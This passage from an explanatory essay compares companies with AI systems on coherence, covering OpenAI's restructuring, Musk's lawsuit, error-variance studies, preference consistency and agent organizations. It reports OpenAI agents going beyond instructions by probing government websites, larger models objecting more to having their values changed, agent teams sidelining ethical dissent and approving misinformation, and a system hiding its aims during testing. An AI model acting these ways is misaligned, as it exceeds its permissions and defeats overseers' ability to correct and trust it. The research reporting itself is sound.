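| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example the nonprofit is better off with ordinary shares as long as OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and would have done better with the caps above that. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the last row. Still, OpenAI expected in 2019 that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed investors and employees. The nonprofit gave up much of its claim on that value for money it could use sooner. It plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

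The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, but overlapping boards and a shared financial interest weaken this control. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs a safety committee with the power to halt the release of new models. The Foundation's wealth now depends on the company's share price, so a director who delays a profitable model may reduce what the Foundation can spend on medical research.

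### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charity's purpose and enriching themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm and was trying to hurt a competitor of his company, xAI.

In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, and Musk's lawyers said he would appeal. Fortune (2026) noted that the decision could clear the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. By then the company was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

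The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, but witnesses argued about it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it received. His opinion assumed Musk's version of the facts was true. OpenAI's lawyer asked him which part of the mission the nonprofit could not afford, given that its stake was now worth about $200 billion. Schizer answered that it could have had more. Sutskever, whose own stake was worth about $7 billion, defended the changes he had seen. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

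### Has profit become the goal?

Much of this history looks like OpenAI gradually giving in to investors. It gave up its ban on private returns in 2019 and its caps on them in 2025, and in between it lost most of the directors who had been willing to dismiss its chief executive. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company eventually dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

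The same events could also be explained as a coalition renegotiating its terms. OpenAI's founders always wanted both to lead AI research and to make AI safe, and they disagreed about who should be in charge. As computers became more expensive, the people who could pay for them got better terms. But they did not get everything, because two state officials helped keep the nonprofit in control and its safety committee can still block a release.

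The need for money fits both accounts. An organization that cared only about safe AGI would also raise billions if it believed it had to build AGI itself. Testimony at the trial indicated that OpenAI's leaders believed this. Campbell disagreed, saying the computing power OpenAI needed for commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Voluntary decisions that cost OpenAI money would be better evidence. In September 2026 it stopped training its latest models after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this was its second halt in three months. The first followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. Stopping gives competitors time to catch up, and President Donald Trump had said that the United States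 would not be "putting on brakes". But lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and an agent that broke into a government database could cost OpenAI far more than a delay. A company interested only in long-run profit might have done the same, as with the airlines that replaced aircraft after a crash.

OpenAI has also held back its most powerful models. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described arguments inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. People with direct knowledge of the risks feared executives would choose profit. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

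These reports make it hard to describe OpenAI as wanting only profit, because many of the people it depends on clearly want something else. Part of the dispute is about facts, such as whether anyone can control the models, but the fear that executives will put profit first is about aims. Holding a model back is only a partial sacrifice, since OpenAI could still use it for its own research or sell products built with it. The company would give up more if it withheld a model that its lawyers, but not its safety researchers, considered safe enough to sell.

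OpenAI's leaders then proposed limits on AI itself. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, suggested that all the leading companies agree on limits and measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30 Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Under their proposal, a company would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

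People who feared losing control of AI would make such a proposal, but so might a company that wanted to spend less on a race. A limit that binds everyone disadvantages OpenAI much less than one it accepts alone, and it could protect a company already near the front. The promise in the 2018 charter was more demanding, because it required OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival that was ahead. OpenAI kept the charter when it restructured in 2025, but Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve safety problems before going further.

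## Ranking organizations, animals and AI models by intelligence and coherence

As OpenAI became far more capable between 2015 and 2026, its behavior became harder to explain by a single aim. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He tested the idea by asking people he knew to rank organizations, living creatures and AI models by intelligence and coherence.

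### The survey

Four volunteers listed 60 entities in total, each covering one category: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies, governments and charities. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis.

He asked the first group how intelligent each entity was, based on its capability and regardless of how effectively it used that capability. He asked the second group one question phrased in three ways. They had to consider how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well it fitted "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

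The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the organizations that the first group ranked as more intelligent. It ranked the US Congress among the least coherent. The same pattern held among living creatures and among AI models. Comparisons between these categories mean less, because at least one rater ranked every organization as more intelligent than every individual human on the grounds that organizations are made of humans.

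Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. All 14 volunteers knew him and had a PhD or were working towards one, mostly in neuroscience or machine learning. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood that term differently.

The question's wording probably led some raters to treat having several goals as incoherence. A firm that always gave up the same amount of profit to avoid an accident fits the first version of the question, because a single utility function can include both profit and safety. But a rater who took "a single fixed utility function" to mean a single goal would rank the firm low. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of a later study, argued that the first two versions bring to mind an agent that wants something simple, which is why a thermostat can seem more coherent than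 Google. If so, the result partly reflects the more complicated aims of more capable organizations.

Raters may also mistake plans they don't understand for disorder. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but seem less so because we understand less of what they do.

He would prefer an objective measure, such as the share of an organization's money or staff time spent on activities unrelated to its mission. Measuring this would still require judgement, since it is unclear whether fundraising counts as part of a charity's mission. For the March of Dimes after 1958, a researcher would also have to decide whether work on birth defects served the mission.

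### Measuring how randomly AI models fail

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with repeated attempts in a follow-up study for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They gave AI models each task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from that average. The study measures the share of total error across all tasks that comes from variance. A score of 0% means the model fails the same way every time, and a score near 100% means its failures have almost no consistent direction.

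The arithmetic is simplest for programming tasks, where a program either passes or fails each of several tests. If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its attempts, then for that test

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p × (1 − p)

and the two add up to 1 − p, which is how often it fails. Suppose four models each make many attempts at a program that has to pass four tests:

| What the model does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
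|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the same three tests every time and always fails the fourth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test in 75% of attempts | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |
| Passes each test in 99% of attempts | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| Never passes any test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The first two models fail equally often. The first consistently fails on the same kind of problem, while the second makes unpredictable errors and would do better if it could try again.

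An agent can also fail in the same way every time without having a consistent wrong goal. The grocery chains' uniform prices would count almost entirely as bias, although nobody at the chains wanted to earn less.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result is that errors became more random the longer a model worked on a task. They found this with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and AI safety questions, though they did not test every model on every task. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

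Models reason longer about harder questions, and a commenter on the critique thought the result almost inevitable because any agent makes more random mistakes on hard tasks. Hägele and colleagues partly answered this by comparing attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much more random. This comparison still does not show that long reasoning causes randomness, since a model may reason longer because it is already confused. Likewise, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion.

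Deliberately allowing more reasoning slightly reduced the randomness for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more, but an agent can't do this with an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though those results were very noisy. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell as models grew on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

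Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

### When a nearly perfect agent counts as incoherent

RobertM, who wrote the critique, objected that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would score as hugely incoherent. The third model in the table, for example, passes 99% of the time but scores 99% for incoherence, while the model that never passes scores 0%. RobertM wrote that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. Another commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect player could look incoherent.

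RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments on model size, coherence stayed the same or improved in larger models, although the abstract emphasized the cases where it got worse. He gave little weight to the models trained to imitate a procedure, because the small ones missed the target through lack of ability rather than because they had a different goal.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), a later re-analysis, found a further problem with the formula used in the multiple-choice tests behind the main size results. The formula treats a model's most common answer as almost its entire average behaviour. If that answer is right, all the remaining error counts as variance, whether the model is wrong in one of 30 attempts or in ten. Larger models' most common answers are right more often, so the formula alone can produce the reported trend.

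One of the study's authors replied to RobertM that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study had not looked at how few errors a model makes, or at whether the errors within a single attempt point the same way. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. The paper's revised abstract replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between a model's intelligence and this measure "inconsistent".

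The measure may still be relevant to whether AI systems will pursue a wrong goal. One commenter argued that a very capable system with such a goal would usually know the best way to pursue it, and so would fail in much the same way each time. Random failures would then be some evidence against that danger. RobertM answered that a system hiding its aims could look incoherent but friendly throughout testing. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes, so a high score does not tell a developer what to fix.

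### A company that grows from ten employees to thousands

Another participant in the debate thought both sides were partly right because they meant different things by coherence. This participant proposed the term "relative coherence" for how well an agent's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve, and "absolute coherence" for the ability to put many things together at all. The participant's example was Google, which probably has less relative coherence than when it had fewer than ten employees, but is far more capable.

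Two people duplicating each other's work in a company of ten will probably notice within hours. In a company of 20,000, two departments may spend a year building the same software, and a third may refuse to use either version because its managers have their own targets. But only the large company can design a chip, build data centres for it and sell the results in fifty countries.

Sohl-Dickstein suggested a rough formula that captures both effects:

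effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently

If 90% of the work in the small company serves a common plan, the company gets nine person-days of useful work each day. If the share in the large company is only 40%, it gets 8,000. The large company is less than half as coherent in relative terms, but it coordinates almost 900 times as much work. Its share would have to fall below 0.045% before it got less done than the small company.

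American war production in 1942 fits this description. Moving the steel that lay idle in some shipyards would have helped a great deal, yet the country's total output was growing fast.

The survey's raters probably had something like relative coherence in mind. If so, their rankings are modest evidence that organizations do not become single-goal maximizers simply by becoming more capable. They are much weaker evidence that capable agents are harmless. A commenter pointed out that an agent with a large enough advantage in intelligence could permanently disempower a more coherent one, and might leave its own inconsistencies alone because it had better uses for the effort. The commenter expected agents with unlimited goals to be an exception because they have more to gain from making themselves coherent first.

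### Do larger language models have more consistent preferences?

Sohl-Dickstein's raters thought more intelligent AI models were less coherent, but *Utility Engineering* found the opposite when it tested models' preferences directly. The researchers wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

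Stable preferences are compatible with the results on long reasoning. Choosing between two sentences takes one step, while a programming task may take hundreds, and an agent with stable preferences can still fail to act on them consistently over that many steps. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60% of the time.

Larger models' preferences also became more alike, perhaps because their training data overlapped, but they did not converge on power. Models of every size moderately liked non-coercive power, and most larger models opposed gaining power by force more strongly than smaller ones did. Larger models did, however, object more to having their values changed, as one would expect of any agent that wants its present aims fulfilled.

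Wang and colleagues, who made models start the tasks they chose, partly confirmed the trend. When models chose between questions to answer, the correlation between capability and circular preferences was −0.67. But some of the weaker models tended to favor the first option listed, and others the second. Excluding the most biased models weakened the correlation for questions to −0.60 and mostly eliminated a similar trend for professional tasks. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the reason.

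Ajayi and colleagues, who varied how attractive each outcome was, found no such rise in coherence with model size. On average across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of comparisons met their strict standard. GPT-5.4-Nano, the smallest model of its family, scored 58.2% with step-by-step reasoning, well above the full-sized GPT-5.4 without it. The models seldom misjudged which version of an outcome was better when they compared the versions directly, but they became inconsistent when they had to weigh each version against something else, especially on religion and personal freedom.

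Other tests suggest that models' consistency depends on the topic. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the models' financial choices were between 95.7% and 100% free of circular preferences. Moral choices were less consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas each, and a single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of answers. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets fitting.

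The remaining inconsistency may have a pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Such circles occurred too often to be explained by random errors around a single ranking. A mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent, often predicted the choices better. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts". It can produce circular choices much as majority voting did on the three-member board.

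A model may have absorbed the conflicting values of the many people who wrote its training text, which would make it resemble a coalition. But the number of rankings needed to describe a model's choices varied greatly. Gemma 4 31B's choices fit a single ranking for the moral dilemmas but took about three for the jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B's took about three even for the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order. Conflicting guesses about the facts can therefore also produce several rankings, so finding several in a model's moral choices does not prove that it has several sets of values.

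## How trained AI systems differ from organizations

A language model whose choices fit several rankings may resemble a coalition, but no part of it can resign, hire a lawyer or leave work at the end of the day, as members of an organization can. How well the history of companies and states applies to trained AI systems depends on differences like this one, most of which should make it easier for an AI system to act as one agent.

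### Are corporations just too weak?

Grace compared AI systems with corporations and considered some replies, including that corporations might be safe because they consist of people who can restrain them, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. She suggests that unless AI systems differ from corporations in one of these ways, advanced AI might leave us in something like the present world, where powerful systems with their own goals cause problems that people can mostly control.

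In an Arbital article, Yudkowsky describes many differences between companies and AI systems. He argues that companies far outperform individuals only on work they can split up. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. A company also can't think faster than its employees do, whereas an AI system could run faster and put more computing power into a single line of thought.

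Others rate organizations more highly. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports preliminary evidence that groups often beat individuals of similar average intelligence. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, because a group can beat its average member without beating its best one. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* takes a middle position. It finds that corporations come closest to the collective kind of superintelligence among Bostrom's three kinds (speed, collective and quality).

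One objection is that companies fail to maximize anything only because they plan badly. That explains the grocery chains well, since they may never have known how much their uniform prices cost them. It explains the American supply officers of 1942 less well, because they kept defending their own programmes after seeing figures that showed their combined orders were impossible.

### Parts that cannot quit

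Employees have families, ambitions and beliefs of their own, and they can leave. When OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, staff got the decision reversed by threatening to quit. Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of a company that would gain from having a rival's chief executive assassinated. The people who arranged the killing would risk prison but receive only part of the benefit. Even the people who make up a tobacco company would object to being killed in pursuit of its goal.

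As far as anyone knows, the parts of a neural network have no interests outside it, so a network lacks one of the main reasons why organizations keep several goals. It also lacks a safeguard, since no part of it can refuse an order or call a journalist. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) compare companies with groups of AI agents in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. They note that incentives in a company depend on contracts, how visible the work is and the balance of risk and reward, while incentives in a group of AI agents depend on a reward function that someone specifies.

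An AI system may have conflicting aims even though it has no employees, because training could produce tendencies that conflict, as shard theory predicts. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They compared DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, with the otherwise similar DeepSeek-V3 on 8,262 problems. After adjusting for length, R1 was about 34 percentage points more likely to pose questions and answer them, and 21 points more likely to switch perspective. In a separate experiment, small models rewarded only for correct answers in the right format began to question themselves and change perspective more often.

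So training against a single score can increase argument inside a model. But these arguments are mostly about how to solve a problem, and all sides serve the same goal of finding the right answer. They resemble a debate between advisers who share the President's aims but disagree about the facts.

### What members can tell one another

People can pass on only a small part of what they know, and they slant some of that to get the decisions they want. *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines Google replacing 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive. The copies would send what they learned back to a central AI, partly as internal representations instead of written reports. None of them would have a career to protect, so the agency problem inside the company would disappear, but it would get worse between the central AI and the shareholders, who would know no more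 than they do now. The essay gives only a 25% chance that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

Better communication would settle disputes that come from ignorance but not disputes over values, though copies of one system might have few of those. Current AI agents mostly communicate in ordinary text, and they can be bad at using what another agent knows. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put four models in a team, let them discuss each problem for four rounds and took a majority vote. On five sets of difficult questions, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. The teams still fell short when the researchers told them which member was the expert, whereas human teams given this information usually match their expert.

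The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Compromising also protected them from sabotage, since a member instructed to mislead the others did little damage. Discussion also takes a lot of computation. According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the number of model runs in a team debate grows with the number of agents multiplied by the number of rounds. Digital workers therefore do not automatically share everything they know, although a system built to exchange internal representations might come closer.

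### How strongly markets select

Economic models of selection ask which firms will be left in the end. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, asks instead how much selection there has been time for. He starts from the Price equation, a general result in evolutionary biology:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

A firm's relative fitness is the number of successors it leaves, counting itself if it survives, divided by the average for all firms. The covariance is positive when firms with more of the characteristic tend to leave more successors. This simple form of the equation assumes that successors fully inherit the characteristic.

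Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms, half of which pursue only profit. In every five-year period, 10% of the profit-only firms fail, compared with 20% of the firms that also have other goals. After the first period, 450 profit-only firms and 400 others remain. If 150 new firms replace the failed ones and copy the survivors' goals in the same proportions, the profit-only share rises from 50% to 450/850 = 52.9%. The Price equation gives the same increase. A profit-only firm has a relative fitness of 0.9/0.85, or about 1.059. If we score single-mindedness as 1 for profit-only firms and 0 for the others, its covariance with relative fitness is 0.5 × 1.059 − 0.5, or about 0.029, which matches the rise of 2.9 percentage points.

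Real founders seldom reproduce the company they came from. The table shows what happens if only some new firms inherit a survivor's goals and the rest are equally likely to be of either kind.

| New firms that inherit a survivor's goals | Profit-only share after 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 66% | 67% |
| 20% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| All | 76% | 91% | Nearly 100% |

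Without inheritance, the share stops rising at two thirds because new founders keep bringing the other goals back. Yudkowsky makes the same point about stars. We see fewer of the stars that burn out quickly, but a long-lived star does not pass its long life on to later ones. In his view, competition weeds out companies in the same way, but they barely evolve. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread over 768 generations. Even if companies copied themselves that accurately, they would have had only about ten generations so far.

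He also measures selection in bits, where one bit is enough evidence to double the odds. In the example, surviving for five years raises the odds that a firm cares only about profit by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, or 0.17 bits. A century of survival provides about 3.4 bits. Describing how a complex company works would take hundreds of bits or more, and nearly all of them come from the people who designed it.

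One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that a successful idea can spread to other companies without anything like reproduction. Companies also hire one another's managers and plan deliberately, so they can change much faster than their failure rates suggest. Another reader doubted that imitation works so well, because few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control even after half a century of promotion. Imitation probably also spreads methods more easily than aims, since a grocer can copy a rival's prices without coming to care more about money.

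The private equity buyouts of nursing homes show that a determined owner can change a firm within a few years, without waiting for its competitors to fail. But Yudkowsky's argument is convincing as an account of selection alone, and it weakens the evidence for both sides. It casts doubt on Kuipers's claim that selection has filled the world with wealth-seeking corporations, and it makes the survival of firms with several goals weak evidence of what much stronger selection would do.

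### Hundreds of updates in three nights

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. A network attempts a task, and a formula scores the result. The training program then calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers, or weights, would affect the score, and adjusts them all slightly to improve it. By contrast, the owner of a company can dismiss a manager or change his bonus but can't directly adjust what he cares about.

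Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares the feedback companies get from bankruptcy with the feedback AI systems get from training. A bankruptcy provides one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions, and nobody can be sure whether the company failed because it hired the wrong accountant or spent too little on research. Training can use results much more efficiently. Branwen's example is a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that learned to play the video game Pong. Suppose it plays 100 games of 200 moves each and wins 12. Training makes all 2,400 moves from the won games more likely and all 17,600 from the lost games less likely. Good moves in lost games become less likely too, but over thousands of games good moves turn up more often in wins, so the errors average out.

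In three nights on a laptop, Karpathy's program played about 200,000 games, went through about 800 updates and became slightly better than the computer opponent. At 20 rounds of selection per century, the industry in the example would need 4,000 years for 800 rounds. Each round only removes whole firms, while an update can adjust every weight in the network. According to Branwen, an evolutionary method that used only final scores needed 3 to 10 times as much experience to learn similar games.

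Training acts on a system's behaviour, which leaves open what the system will value. The score may reward several things, such as helpfulness and honesty. Training should then push the system to trade these off at a consistent rate, making it coherent without giving it a single goal. An aim that lowers the score will tend to weaken with each update, whereas a manager in an organization with enough slack can keep a pet project going for years. But training doesn't select against an aim that never affects the score. It may even strengthen an aim that began as a means to a high score until the system pursues it for its own sake, much as natural selection led mammals to value friendship and play.

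### Markets as a check on planning

Branwen is mainly interested in how fast and slow feedback work together. Inside a company, people plan with measures they can check every day, such as the number of users, but these can be wrong. Profit and bankruptcy provide slower, much more reliable feedback, so the market acts as an outer check on the company's planning. A large company can plan badly for a long time before this check takes effect. The retailer Sears, for example, took decades to decline. Branwen quotes Leon Trotsky's complaint that Soviet officials, who had freed themselves from the market, badly overestimated their ability to plan without it.

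AI researchers have used the same arrangement in training. In 2018 a DeepMind team trained 30 agents to play a video game in which teams capture each other's flags. During a match, each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as taking a flag. An agent could collect many of these rewards and still lose, so after each set of matches the training process replaced weak agents with copies of better ones, altered in ways that included changes to their internal rewards. The process selected agents only for winning, but each agent learned from a mixture of rewards for other events that tended to lead to a win.

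A firm has a similar structure, since a market that rewards only profit may leave its departments caring about quality, sales or their own budgets. But while the outer check corrected the flag-capturing agents' faulty inner aims after a set of matches, the market may not correct a company's until after its founders have died. Once developers stop training an AI system and put it to work, nothing automatically corrects its inner aims in this way, so they could guide it for a long time in situations where they no longer fit the original goal.

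### Copying a whole company

Branwen thinks that if companies could reproduce, the descendants of one extremely efficient company would have taken over industry after industry. In reality, a new division often lacks whatever made its parent successful, because a company consists of particular people. Developers, however, can copy an AI system exactly. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that they will copy entire teams that work well together, and that AI firms will therefore evolve in a way that human firms can't. That would move AI firms from the first rows of the table to the last.

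However, exact copying can also prevent selection. In the same article about corporations, Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that any copying error would make the instructions useless. All working machines would then be identical, and the covariance in the Price equation would be close to zero. Similarly, if a developer runs a million copies of one model, market competition can select between that model and a rival's, but not among the copies, which all keep whatever mixture of values the original had.

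Copies of one model should find it easier to cooperate than employees do. But they may receive different instructions, and a copy told to cut costs may work against one told to protect customers. It can then be unclear how many agents there are. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that courts will have to work this out before they can hold anyone responsible for what a network of AI systems has done.

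### Companies staffed by AI agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that a group of agents often doesn't behave like one agent, even when every agent is the same model. Such a group has no employees with private lives or rival careers, which suggests that these aren't the only reasons organizations lose sight of their aims.

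The researchers gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organizations of agents. In ten of the tasks, each organization was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another. The researchers based these ten tasks on conduct that US regulators had alleged to be illegal. For example, one client wanted a regional bank to earn more, as the lender Countrywide had allegedly done by discriminating against borrowers. The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles when false stories attracted more readers, and the other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

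With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better on the business goals than single agents did but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. In a blind rating of a sample of the consultancy proposals, people gave the organizations' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Single agents refused more tasks, but that explained only about a fifth of the difference.

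Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the rest. Agents responsible for a narrow task, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. Others raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to promote misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program. The agents had no budgets to defend, but they behaved rather like the supply officers who cared only about their own part of the war programme.

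In Cyert and March's coalitions, members can bargain for extra goals. The opposite happened in the AI consultancy, where members who cared about something other than the business goal lost their influence, and only that goal remained. An AI organization may therefore move closer to a single goal than any of its members would alone, because its dissenters have nothing to bargain with.

The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group, and the OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Changing how the organization was arranged made little difference across 90 versions. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the exact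 scores matter less than the finding that a group can have different priorities from the agents in it.

### One theory for minds and groups

If a group of agents can behave like a badly run company, perhaps one theory should describe both companies and individual minds. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed such a theory in 2025, called coalitional agency. It treats an agent as a set of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, each of which may be made up of even smaller agents. The theory is meant to apply equally to the drives in one person, the people in a company and the countries in an alliance.

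In standard theory, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that, under certain assumptions, a group of expected-utility maximizers should maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo finds this too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share, and each values every extra cake as much as the last. If Alice's utility has a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4, she gets all ten. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cakes gives the same total. They could toss a coin for the cakes, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

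Ngo would rather have the members of an agent agree on a procedure that it is in each member's interest to follow honestly. In the simplest example, Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece. For larger problems, he suggests that the members might pool their beliefs through a prediction market, bid for control of the agent's actions and vote on its values, which would be more like having a constitution than a utility function.

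Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out when all the parts of an agent can gain from combining. They describe each part by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours. To combine two equally important parts, one multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that two parts of a person both strongly favour an evening of work:

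| Outcome | First part | Second part | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 90% | 90% | 90.8% |
| Read | 7% | 3% | 4.6% |
| Sleep | 3% | 7% | 4.6% |

How well a part does is measured by the average logarithm of its own probabilities, weighted by each outcome's current probability. For both parts, this rises from −0.386 when they act alone to −0.381 when they combine. Each part's second choice becomes less likely, but the outcome they both like best becomes slightly more likely. If they simply averaged their probabilities, the figure would fall to −0.403. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never benefit one part without harming another. The same is true of two parts with different preferences when there are only two possible outcomes. For some sets of parts, no choice of weights lets them all gain. These theorems show what is possible, but not whether a given AI system contains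 such parts.

Critics of coalitional agency think that ideal bargainers would not stop at a constitution. Alice and Bob would renegotiate any arrangement that left both worse off than they could be. The only agreements that leave no way for both to gain are ones that a single expected-utility maximizer would carry out, sometimes after a coin toss to choose how much weight each person gets, so Alice and Bob might as well merge into one. The cake problem is also less serious if each extra cake is worth less than the last. For example, if the value of cakes to each person is the square root of how many they have, equal weights split ten cakes five and five, while giving Alice twice Bob's weight gets her eight and him two.

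Ngo accepts the mathematics but doubts that real agents could keep to such a deal. Each would have a reason to lie about what it wanted, and to back out once it saw it was going to lose. This describes ministers in a cabinet well, but it may not fit the parts of a neural network as closely, because training can keep adjusting all of them until their trade-offs agree. That is a reason to expect trained AI systems to be more coherent than organizations. But the merged agent would still value both Alice's cakes and Bob's. It would value only Alice's if Bob accepted a weight of zero, which he would do only if he had no power to refuse.
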